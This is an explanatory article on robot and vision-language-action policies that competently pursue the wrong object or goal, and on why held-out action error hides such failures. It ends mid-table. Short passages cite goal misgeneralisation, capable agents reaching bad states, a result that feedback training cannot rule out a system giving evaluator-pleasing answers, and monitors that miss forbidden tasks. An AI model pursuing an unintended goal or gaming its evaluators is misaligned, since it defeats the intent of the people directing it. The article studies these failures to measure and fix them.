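# Measuring when robot and action models pursue the wrong object or goal

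## What counts as acting on the wrong goal

A robot policy is a model that maps what a robot observes, and often a written instruction, to the actions the robot takes. Many failures of these models are failures of movement, such as when the gripper closes on air or a cup slips out of it. In other cases, the robot moves well but does something nobody asked for. *FIT-MAC* (2026), a paper about correcting policies while they run, gives an example from a simulated tabletop with a plate, a ramekin (a small baking dish) and more than one bowl. The instruction asks for the bowl that is not between the plate and the ramekin, but the arm successfully grasps the one that is.

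A *wrong-goal failure* occurs when the policy acts competently on an object, action or goal other than the intended one. In an *execution failure*, the policy aims at the right goal but does not complete it. The distinction is hard to apply, partly because of how these models learn.

### How a policy learns and acts

Most current robot policies learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) represents one demonstration as a run of T observation–action pairs plus a single instruction for the whole run. *Behaviour cloning* trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation and its instruction. A loss function measures how far each predicted action is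 from the recorded one, with no term for objects such as bowls or plates, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy as π(A | o). Here o is the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and A is an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions that the model predicts together. The robot executes the chunk, the model receives new images, and the cycle repeats.

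A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy of this sort that starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Its builders hope that knowing what a ramekin is will help it handle one. A *world action model* (WAM) predicts future images together with the actions, and most current ones start from a video generator. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes some systems that first generate a video of a possible future and then work out which actions would produce it, and others that generate video and actions jointly or use video prediction only as an extra training task. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, the video generator contributes knowledge of how scenes change but little skill with language, so VLAs and WAMs may well go wrong for different reasons.

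Either way the network has to turn its internal activity into motor commands, and three methods are common:

- **Tokens one at a time.** The designers divide the range of each action into bins and give every bin a symbol. The model then emits these symbols one after another, each depending on the ones before, as a language model emits words.
- **Denoising, or diffusion.** The model starts from random numbers in the shape of an action chunk and removes the noise step by step until a usable movement remains.
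- **Flow matching.** In the version that *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets out, the network sees a blend tε + (1 − t)a of random noise ε and a demonstrated chunk a, and learns to predict the direction ε − a. At run time it starts from pure noise (t = 1) and follows the predicted direction back to a clean chunk (t = 0), usually in fewer steps than diffusion needs.

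None of these methods has to average over the movements that would make sense in a scene. This helps when there are several good ways to grasp a bowl, but it also means that, with two bowls on the table, the policy can produce a clean, decisive reach for either one.

### Recordings and rollouts

The two basic ways to test a policy are *open-loop* and *closed-loop*. Open-loop scoring uses recorded demonstrations that were not used in training. At each step, the evaluator feeds the policy the recorded observation and measures the distance between the predicted action and the demonstrator's. The average of these distances is the *held-out action error*. The policy's predictions don't affect later observations, which all come from the recording. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated robot carries out the predicted actions, which determine what the cameras record next. Each such run is called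 a *rollout*.

Open-loop scoring is easy to run and repeat, but it treats the recorded path as fixed. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models what happens when a robot leaves that path. Each wrong action takes it further from the situations it trained on, which makes another error more likely. Open-loop scoring misses this effect. It can also penalize a policy that has done nothing wrong, because the recorded action may be only one of several valid approaches (*WorldToken*, 2026). *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) gives a driving example. If a stopped car in the training data usually stays stopped, a policy can learn to predict "stay stopped". That prediction is right on most recorded frames, but a car driven by the policy may never start moving again.

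The two tests differ even more in the choice of target, because the policy has to choose an object during a rollout, whereas the demonstrator has already chosen the bowl in a recording.

### Three descriptions of one movement

Suppose the robot puts the right bowl on the plate. We can describe this as a series of joint angles and gripper openings recorded many times a second, as the bowl from beside the cabinet ending up on the plate, or as somebody's breakfast table being ready. All three descriptions are true, but what counts as a mistake depends on which one we use. If the robot approaches from the left instead of the right, the joint angles change throughout, but the other two descriptions stay the same. If it moves an identical bowl instead, it has chosen the wrong object, but the breakfast table may still be ready.

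The *intended abstraction* is the level at which the designer states the intention. For most robot instructions, this is the middle level, which covers objects, relations, actions and their order. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale et al., 2025) defines a task as a set of possible starting scenes, an instruction, and a success function that returns 1 or 0 for a whole sequence of states and actions. The success function should capture the intended abstraction, but it may not. If it checks only that a bowl is on the plate, it will return 1 even when the robot has moved the wrong bowl.

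Their taxonomy also sorts changes in wording by whether the robot's behaviour should change too. "Put the orange object on the plate" should produce the same movement as "put carrot on plate". Changing "pick carrot" to "pick knife" changes the object, changing "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle" changes the action, and replacing the plate with the sink changes the destination. A policy that pursues the intended goal has to ignore the first kind of change and respond to the others, but joint angles alone do not show which kind a given change is.

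Sometimes the intended goal is less definite than the designer thinks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the goal was "lines" or "yellow things", which the training never required anyone to decide.

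Prohibitions need slightly different treatment because they name no goal. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) gives every instruction a set of allowed outcomes. "Do c" allows only c, while "Do not f" allows everything except f, including achieving nothing. A stalled arm therefore counts as an execution failure under "Do c" but complies fully with "Do not f".

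### Four outcomes

Once the intended abstraction is fixed, a rollout in which the robot commits to an object can be judged separately on whether the target was right and whether the robot completed the act.

| | Robot completes the act | Robot does not complete it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right target** | Success: the requested bowl ends up on the plate | Execution failure: the robot grips the requested bowl and drops it |
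| **Wrong target** | Wrong-goal failure: another bowl ends up on the plate | Wrong choice and failed attempt: the robot grips another bowl and drops it |

A plain success rate counts the top left cell as success and combines the other three as failure. The grading prompt in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asks both which object the gripper touched and whether it closed around it, so a failed grasp of the wrong object is recorded separately. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists choosing the wrong object, relation or order under "instruction adherence failures", separate from grasp errors, which it attributes to misalignments of less than a centimetre or a wrist rolled to the wrong angle.

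Cases in the bottom right cell are the easiest for a scoring scheme to miss. Srivastava and Aqlan identify a rollout's goal as the first task whose end state holds for five steps, and they count a rollout that reaches no such state as a stall. This is sensible for checking whether a robot carried out a forbidden task, but it counts a fumbled grab at the wrong object as a stall, just like a fumbled grab at the right one. To separate them, an evaluator needs an earlier event to mark the policy's *commitment*, such as the first object that the robot moves by a set distance. Some rollouts contain no such event and belong in none of the four cells.

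Other cases are borderline. Alongside its wrong-bowl example, *FIT-MAC* describes an arm that picks up the correct bowl but puts it in the ramekin instead of on the plate, and it treats this as a local execution error. The taxonomy in *Experiences from Benchmarking* would count a wrong relation as a failure to follow the instruction. Both readings are defensible. The right one depends on whether the arm was heading for the ramekin all along or was aiming for the plate and missed, which can't be determined from the bowl's final position.

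The definitions do not require a goal to exist inside the network, although words like "aim" and "choice" suggest one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the object a robot policy selects as behavioural evidence about its target, not as a direct reading of an intention.

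### Why more skill does not help

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. A robot that drops the right bowl may need more grasping practice or just a second attempt, but a second attempt won't correct a robot that has chosen the wrong bowl. *FIT-MAC* therefore uses one mechanism to redirect the arm to another object and a different one to recover from a bad grasp or placement. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, similarly distinguish a policy's notion of "what to do" from its ability to do it, and score the two separately.

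*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains how greater skill can make matters worse, using the example of a policy that plans ahead with two learned models. One model predicts the results of each action, and the other scores those results. Better predictions will normally make the policy somewhat less clumsy. But if the scores systematically favour the wrong results, better predictions also make the policy better at reaching them. Many robot policies don't separate prediction from scoring this neatly, so the argument applies to them only as an intuition.

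Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose competence made its results worse. In a simulated world, the agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as capably and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still. Langosco and colleagues make the more general point that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

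These arguments come from games and thought experiments, and the ranking can easily reverse on a kitchen counter, where dropping a knife is worse than picking up the wrong spoon. But the case for measuring wrong targets separately doesn't really depend on which failure does more harm. The two failures need different repairs, and wrong targets are harder to notice, because a bowl set neatly on a plate doesn't look like a failure the way a dropped bowl does. Srivastava and Aqlan point out that existing run-time monitors for VLAs predict whether the instructed task will fail, and weren't designed to flag a robot competently performing a forbidden task.

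### When training leaves the goal open

A *generalisation failure* is bad behaviour in a situation that is *out of distribution*, meaning that it differs in some respect from those seen in training. In Shah and colleagues' general account, training selects a setting of the network's parameters by its score on the training data. Two settings can both score well there but behave differently on new inputs, and which one training arrives at depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random starting values. Sometimes the robot loses its capability in the new situation and gets stuck or flails. If it remains capable but pursues the wrong goal, the failure is roughly what researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

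The purest form of acting on the wrong goal occurs when the right and wrong goals required the same behaviour throughout training. In a video game that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the far right end of the level during training. After they moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the far right end, generally ignoring the coin.

Robot datasets can have the same property. Li and colleagues observe that each of the block tasks behind several of their test scenes has one fixed goal, which the instructions merely paraphrase, so the instruction never has to distinguish between objects. *LangForce* (2026) contrasts scenes that each go with a single task, where the image alone identifies the task, with scenes that several tasks share. Suppose that every demonstration in one kitchen scene moves the black bowl to the plate. A policy that uses the instruction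 and an *instruction-blind* policy, whose choices do not depend on it, can predict exactly the same actions on all of those demonstrations and so have equal losses. Setting some of the demonstrations aside for testing does not help to distinguish the two policies, because those also move the black bowl to the plate.

Several features of robot data make the blind solution more likely. According to *APT* (2026), the T image-action pairs in a demonstration share one instruction, so the data are at least T times richer in images and actions than in language. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that a scene usually permits many tasks but the demonstrations cover only a few, so the scene's appearance becomes associated with those few. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that when a large dataset consists of narrow collections that differ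 sharply from each other, features irrelevant to the task also come to predict the action.

An instruction-blind policy has done everything its data required, so "wrong" has to refer to the designer's intention and not to the training loss. The problem also arises when the data give some information about the goal. In a small grid game that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent received reward for apples and never for shields, so its training data did indicate that apples were the goal. But monsters were nearly always present in the short training episodes, and shields protect against monsters. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for systems that answer questions. Even if the feedback is never mistaken, no training method that relies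 only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system rather than one that gives the answers its evaluators would accept.

Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. This condition matters a good deal for robots. If a robot has never managed to lift a teapot and takes the mug beside it, its behavior doesn't clearly show that it was pursuing the wrong object.

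## How a low average error can hide the wrong choice

Behaviour cloning scores a policy one step at a time and adds up the results. For a demonstration of T steps with instruction g, the loss is

L = ℓ(â₁, a₁) + ℓ(â₂, a₂) + … + ℓ(â_T, a_T)

Here a_t is what the demonstrator did at step t, â_t is what the policy predicts from the recorded observation and the instruction, and ℓ measures how far apart the two are. For policies that give a probability for every possible action instead of a single prediction, ℓ is −log π(a_t | o_t, g), which is small if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a high probability. Training minimises the average of L over all the demonstrations. Held-out action error is a similar sum over new demonstrations, divided by the number of steps.

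This sum weights every step equally and has no term for the object the demonstrator was reaching for. A policy can therefore score well and still choose the wrong object, for four largely separate reasons.

### A few decisive steps among many

In a hypothetical demonstration of 200 steps, there are two bowls on the table. Any competent policy would do much the same thing for 180 of those steps, because the paths to the two bowls differ for only 20. Policy A moves very precisely but heads for the wrong bowl when the paths diverge, while Policy B is slightly imprecise throughout but heads for the right one.

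| | Error on the 180 shared steps | Error on the 20 steps at the fork | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (wrong bowl) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.029 |
| Policy B (right bowl) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.040 |

A's mean error is (180 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.029, more than a quarter lower than B's. Adding another 200 steps of uncontested carrying to the end of the recording widens the gap, because A's mean falls to about 0.02 while B's stays the same.

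The ranking depends on the error measure. Squaring the errors before averaging penalises large ones more heavily, and here it gives B the lower error (0.0016 against 0.0041 for A). But if the paths diverge for seven steps or fewer, A has the lower squared error too.

### What ignoring the instruction costs

The same dilution is easier to quantify for policies that output probabilities, because the amount an instruction-blind policy can lose has an upper limit. The argument below illustrates this with idealised predictors rather than measurements.

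Suppose the table holds k objects and the instructions name each of them equally often. One ideal predictor knows exactly how demonstrators move under each instruction. Another is just as good but never receives the instruction. The best it can do is to give each demonstration the average of the probabilities under the k instructions:

q(demo) = [p(demo | g₁) + … + p(demo | g_k)] / k

One term in the bracket belongs to the true instruction g, and none of the others can be negative. So q(demo) is at least p(demo | g) / k, and taking logarithms gives

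−log₂ q(demo) ≤ −log₂ p(demo | g) + log₂ k

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is the behaviour-cloning loss. The camera images add factors too, but these are the same for both predictors and cancel, provided that the scene responds to the arm and not to the instruction. Ignoring the instruction therefore adds at most log₂ k bits to the total loss for an episode, however long the episode is.

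With four equally likely objects and 200 steps, ignoring the instruction adds 2 bits to the total loss, or 0.01 bits per step. A policy that used the instruction perfectly but gave each of the demonstrator's actions only 99.3% of the correct probability would have the same loss. In rollouts, though, the policy that ignored the instruction would pick the requested object one time in four.

If the scene already determines the task, as in the kitchen where every demonstration moved the black bowl, k is 1 and ignoring the instruction adds nothing to the loss. *LangForce* calls data close to this extreme approximately goal-deterministic. When ignoring the instruction adds 2 bits, training only weakly favors a policy that uses it. A large network might well learn to use the instruction eventually, but an evaluator comparing two average losses could easily overlook the difference.

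The bound holds for losses measured in log-probability. Squared error and the denoising losses of diffusion policies have no exact equivalent. A real instruction-blind policy can also lose more than log₂ k because it is not ideal.

### The recording gives the answer away

The blind predictor lacks those 2 bits only early in the episode. Before the recorded arm moves, any of four objects could be the target. Once the arm starts moving towards one of them, the later observations reveal the target, and the predictor can follow the demonstrator as accurately as it could with the instruction.

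Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize, which is correct for the expert. When the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, it picks at random but still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence of where the prize is. The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, so choosing a box doesn't change the probability that the prize is in it.

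They add that the problem is limited when the observations already identify the task. An instruction does this, but only if the policy uses it. A policy that ignores the instruction faces the same problem as in the two-box example. If it happens to drift slightly towards the left bowl, its cameras record images like those that came just before a reach to the left bowl in training. It will probably then complete the reach as smoothly as if someone had asked for it. Held-out scoring can't expose this, because any drift in the held-out recordings is the demonstrator's.

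Recorded states also hide what happens after an ordinary mistake. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step on the states that the expert visits. If every mistake were harmless, an episode of T steps would contain about Tε of them. In practice one mistake makes the next more likely, an effect known as *compounding error*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short way to estimate the damage. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and a policy that is completely lost from then on pays for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summed over all t, this comes to roughly half of T²ε when ε is small. The usual statement, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, is

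J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of an episode, π* is the expert, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Take T = 200 and ε = 0.001, which looks like 99.9% accuracy on held-out recordings. Harmless mistakes would spoil 0.2 steps per episode on average. The lost-from-then-on calculation gives about 19, and the bound allows 40.

Choosing the wrong object comes close to this worst case. A single early mistake may be enough to direct every later step at the wrong bowl, even if the robot executes those steps well.

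Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The policy runs, the expert labels the states the policy reached with the right actions, and training restarts on all the data collected so far. The policy's total shortfall against the expert then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. DAgger needs an expert on call, which is expensive with a real robot.

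Later work has proved both better and worse results than the quadratic bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the error of plain behaviour cloning can also grow linearly in T if it trains on log-probability, the expert is deterministic, and the policy uses one set of parameters, able to represent the expert, at every time step. The proof compares whole trajectories instead of adding up single-step errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) found that with continuous actions, which robot arms have, a smooth, deterministic policy can have an error during execution that is *exponentially* larger in T than its error on the expert's states, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. In a simulated system built to be hard in this way, diffusion policies did better than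 ordinary regression, and executing actions in chunks helped further, but sending no commands at all still beat every learned policy. The exponential result does not apply if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, so it depends on narrow data as well as on behaviour cloning.

### When a different action is also right

Average error can also make a good choice look bad. Suppose half of the demonstrators pass a vase 10 cm to its left and half pass it 10 cm to its right. A policy that picks one of these paths at random never hits the vase. Compared with a recorded demonstration, it is exactly right half of the time and 20 cm off the other half, so its average error is 10 cm. A policy that heads straight for the vase is always 10 cm off, so it has the same average error. Its mean squared error is lower, at 100 cm² compared with 200 cm² for the policy that avoids the vase.

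The log₂ k calculation also applies to routes. If demonstrators use m equally likely routes and nothing in the observations predicts which one, even an ideal policy that follows the instruction loses log₂ m bits per episode. A policy could therefore lose 2 bits because there are four good routes to the requested bowl, or because it ignores the instruction and there are four bowls. Policy A's error of 0.20 at the fork is ambiguous in the same way, since A could have made the same error by going round to the far side of the right bowl.

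A detail of the scene can also determine whether two actions are interchangeable. *CUPID* (2025), which presents a method for choosing training data, includes a task in which a robot arm pulls a book from a shelf. The right direction to pull, horizontal or vertical, depends on whether another book is lying on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each mostly appeared with a particular background colour. The evaluators kept the background white, the colour that had mostly appeared with horizontal pulls. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a later account of the same experiment, reports that the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and that it succeeded in only 44% of trials. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%.

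### Correlates of the right action

The bookshelf policy had found a feature that accompanied the right action without being the reason for it. On held-out demonstrations with the same mix of backgrounds, that feature would have gone on predicting well. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, made this kind of error a research topic of its own. (They called it causal misidentification; *causal confusion* is the name that stuck.)

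De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well because the light and the braking nearly always coincide. On the road, it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light won't come on until somebody brakes. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to drive properly. De Haan and colleagues suggest looking for this symptom, in which extra information makes a policy worse.

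A policy can predict held-out data more accurately than another and still perform worse when it acts. De Haan and colleagues found this effect in an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, which compared two policies in a realistic video game. One policy received the car's recent path as well as the current image. It had lower perplexity on held-out data, a measure of how badly it predicted the driver (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. De Haan and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately in the Atari game Pong by printing a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen, which lowered validation loss but also lowered the score in play.

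To fix this, they trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert about a few states or by trying out the candidate subsets. Both methods need information from outside the recordings.

Current robot policies show the same pattern with language. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the VLA GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when instructions named a position but only 5% of the time when they named a colour. The word "red" triggered a learned movement, such as moving down, regardless of where the red object was. The data may not fully explain such shortcuts, since *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that VLAs built on different vision-language models differ greatly in how readily they learn them from the same dataset.

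### Copying the last action

The easiest cue for predicting an action is usually the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The recorded driver keeps braking until the light turns green, then accelerates for the rest of the recording. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the recording at every step except the switch from braking to accelerating, but if it were driving, it would never set off. This is an extreme case of dilution because the whole decision falls in a single step.

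A policy can only repeat its previous action if it can work out what that action was, for instance by comparing the last two camera images. To test whether policies did this, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, in six simulated tasks such as hopping and walking. The cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in every task, and in the hopping task the prediction error was about one-eighth as large. Some clones in a running task never started moving. In several earlier studies, a longer history had improved prediction on held-out demonstrations while making performance in the task worse, so overfitting was not the cause. Their method removes information about the previous action from the policy's internal features, except for what that action shares with the next one.

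*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on newer policies. Policies trained by regression still depended on past actions more than the experts did, but diffusion policies depended on them much less than the experts did, which also hurt performance. When demonstrators use several strategies, a policy needs some record of its own movements to stick to one of them. Training the diffusion policies to predict past actions along with future ones brought the dependence close to the experts' level and raised success rates.

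But helping a policy remember can make it perform worse. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit code on buttons that changed position between episodes, so it had to keep track of how many it had pressed. They added that count as an extra training target. The policy's features then predicted the count better on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own rollouts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The held-out score improved while the policy got worse. Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, since near-perfect demonstrations contain very few of the histories a robot produces when it makes mistakes.

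Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, they trained almost 200 diffusion policies and found that long histories did little damage given enough demonstrations and a suitable network. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of the table, moves away, and then must push it back to the side it came from. They counted separately how often the block reached either side and how often that side was correct. When policies with long histories got the block to a side, it was usually the correct one, so most of their failures were in pushing. This is good evidence that memory need not lead to wrong choices, at least for policies trained on one task. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains the failures of diffusion policies.

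### The inertia problem

The stopped car from the first section, which may never start moving again, is an example of copying in driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the *inertia problem* in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy received the car's speed as an input and learned to link low speed with not accelerating, whatever the traffic light showed.

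They measured this in a driving simulator by counting the episodes that failed because the car had stood still, without touching the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these episodes rose with more training data, up to 100 hours of driving, and in most conditions the best driving came from just 10 hours. The extra recordings of ordinary traffic mostly repeated the same situations, including waiting. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image pushed it to use visual cues such as free road ahead, which helped but didn't solve the problem. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reduced the problem further by training explicitly on when to stop and go. Its remaining failures included cars stuck at traffic lights. Moving traffic could set a stalled car going again, but on empty roads nothing did.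 *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still lists shortcut learning as an open challenge for driving systems of this kind.

Robot arms have the same problem. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, a low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball. One diffusion policy never left its rest position in 96% of rollouts, and the VLA SmolVLA stayed there in 47%. Held-out demonstrations can't include this failure because the demonstrator always moved, which is one reason held-out error can be a poor guide to success on the robot. The demonstrations did include idle time before the first movement, and removing it from the training data raised the diffusion policy's successes from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

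*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a student's account of training policies for simulated household chores, describes a robot that jittered in place even though its policy's validation loss looked excellent. The policy had learned to continue whatever motion the robot's joint positions implied, but not to start one. Hiding the joint positions 60% of the time at first, and less often later in training, forced the policy to rely on the cameras.

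A robot that never moves hasn't chosen any object, but its failure to move may have the same cause as a wrong choice. A policy that mainly continues its current motion is also likely to keep moving towards whichever bowl it first drifted to.

### Plausible one at a time, wrong in total

*Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that, unlike those above, can't be seen by watching any single rollout. Suppose an engineer picks maze demonstrations whose lengths are spread evenly over a fixed range, perhaps to control how much power the robot uses. A diffusion model trained on them learns to get through the maze, and each of its paths looks reasonable, but as a group the paths are too long. The paper calls this *physical misgeneralization*.

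To measure the shift, they compute the quantity of interest, such as length or energy, for every generated trajectory and compare its distribution with the intended one. They usually use total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match. They also measure the training data the same way, to check that the shift doesn't come from the measurement itself.

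The cause is again something that the loss leaves out. A slight detour adds almost nothing to the error at any step, but detours lengthen a path much more readily than they shorten it. Nishi and colleagues show the general condition with a quantity that has only two values, each intended to occur half of the time. Let K₁₂ be the probability that small errors turn a trajectory of the first kind into one that measures as the second, and K₂₁ the probability of the reverse. The second value then occurs with probability

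1/2 + (K₁₂ − K₂₁) / 2

If K₁₂ is 0.20 and K₂₁ is 0.05, the result is 57.5% instead of 50%. Errors in both directions don't change the total if they balance.

They tested this explanation by using it to predict the shifts. They took training trajectories, swapped short pieces for similar pieces of other trajectories, added a little noise, and measured the quantity again. The overall size of these disturbances matched the trained model's error, but the calculation used no information about the direction of that error. It predicted almost no change for simple waves, longer paths in the maze, and too much energy for a simulated double pendulum, where noise in position adds apparent speed. The trained diffusion models showed the same shifts.

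Training the model on more of the under-represented trajectories did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Giving it the desired length or energy as an input worked in simple cases but only partly in the maze and pendulum. Re-encoding the trajectories so that the model's likely errors would roughly cancel out worked best. The predictions cover only diffusion models so far, although transformers and two other kinds of network also drifted on one of the synthetic tasks.

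None of these experiments involved an instruction or a choice between objects, but the two-value formula would apply to such a choice. Suppose an engineer balances the demonstrations between two bowls and wants a policy that uses both equally. If small errors near the point where the two paths split switch reaches from the left bowl to the right more often than from right to left, the policy will favour the right bowl. Every rollout would still end in a clean grasp of an acceptable bowl, so only a count over many rollouts would reveal the bias.

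## How well held-out error predicts success on the robot

A computer can score a policy on held-out recordings unattended, but a rollout on a real robot takes minutes of a person's attention, and that person then has to put the objects back. If held-out error predicted success, evaluators could skip most rollouts. Whether it does depends a good deal on which policies they compare.

### Agents in a virtual playroom

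For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a DeepMind team recorded pairs of people in simulated rooms full of toys and furniture. One person asked the other to do a task, such as lifting an object, or to answer a question about the room. The team collected about 610,000 of these episodes, held out a tenth, and trained agents to play the second person's role.

The simplest agent learned by behaviour cloning alone. Another also trained on extra tasks, such as judging whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. Two more agents had the same training and also practised in the rooms, where they received a reward whenever a second network classified their behaviour as human. One of these two practised partly on instructions replayed from the human recordings.

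The two agents that practised were worse at predicting the actions in the held-out recordings than the two that didn't. But they did better on a set of scripted tasks, and people who watched videos of the agents and marked each episode as a success or failure ranked them the same way:

| Training | Episodes judged successful |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20% |
| Cloning and extra exercises | 37% |
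| The same, plus practice | 47% |
| The same, plus practice with replayed instructions | 57% |

Human pairs scored above 90%. In live sessions with a person giving the instructions, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time.

Practice exposes an agent to situations caused by its own mistakes, which are rare in the recordings. Clumsiness was only part of the cloned agent's problem. In a simpler experiment, where the task was always to put a named object on the bed, its scores implied that it carried objects to the bed but picked them at random. The team therefore also measured object choice more directly, by checking in the held-out episodes whether the first object the agent lifted was the one the person had lifted.

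A follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), measured the disagreement across a larger group of agents using *rank correlation*, which is +1 when two measures rank the agents in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The log-probability of held-out human actions had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with success in live sessions. Scripted tasks reached 0.64. The best substitute, at 0.81, was to replay a human recording up to a chosen moment, let the agent take over, and have people judge what it did next.

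Log-probability could identify poor agents, but many of the good ones had similar scores near the top of its range. The DeepMind team attributes this to weighting all steps equally, so that a step in which the agent does nothing counts as much as the one in which it grasps an object. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) develops a possible remedy, which is to score only the critical parts of a demonstration.

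### Choosing a checkpoint

Training software usually saves a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals. In most of machine learning, engineers then keep the checkpoint with the lowest *validation loss*, which is the loss used in training, calculated on held-out data. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested this practice on simulated robot tasks by running 50 rollouts with every checkpoint. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss performed 10% to 100% worse than the best one, depending on the task. Keeping the last checkpoint was also a poor choice.

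Comparing a checkpoint with the best one exaggerates the gap a little, because the best score among 30 or 40 checkpoints in a training run will be partly luck. But luck can't explain the whole gap when the other checkpoint never succeeds.

### Four policies and one green ball

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran a much more detailed comparison on a real arm with parts costing a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green felt ball and drop it in a basket, with two red balls nearby as distractors. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, held out 25, and used the rest to make training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. Cowling's companion paper, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compares the results on the robot with scores on the held-out demonstrations.

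The study covers four kinds of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy learn from the demonstrations alone, ACT by predicting actions directly and Diffusion Policy by denoising. SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained VLAs that use flow matching. The four policies' losses measure different things, so Cowling used held-out action error rather than loss, averaging it over the arm's six joints and over as many future steps as the robot would execute before predicting again. Cowling compared this error with success across 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts.

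The first column of results below gives the rank correlation between error and success. A negative number means lower error went with more success.

| Policy | Error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone (95% range) | Among checkpoints with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
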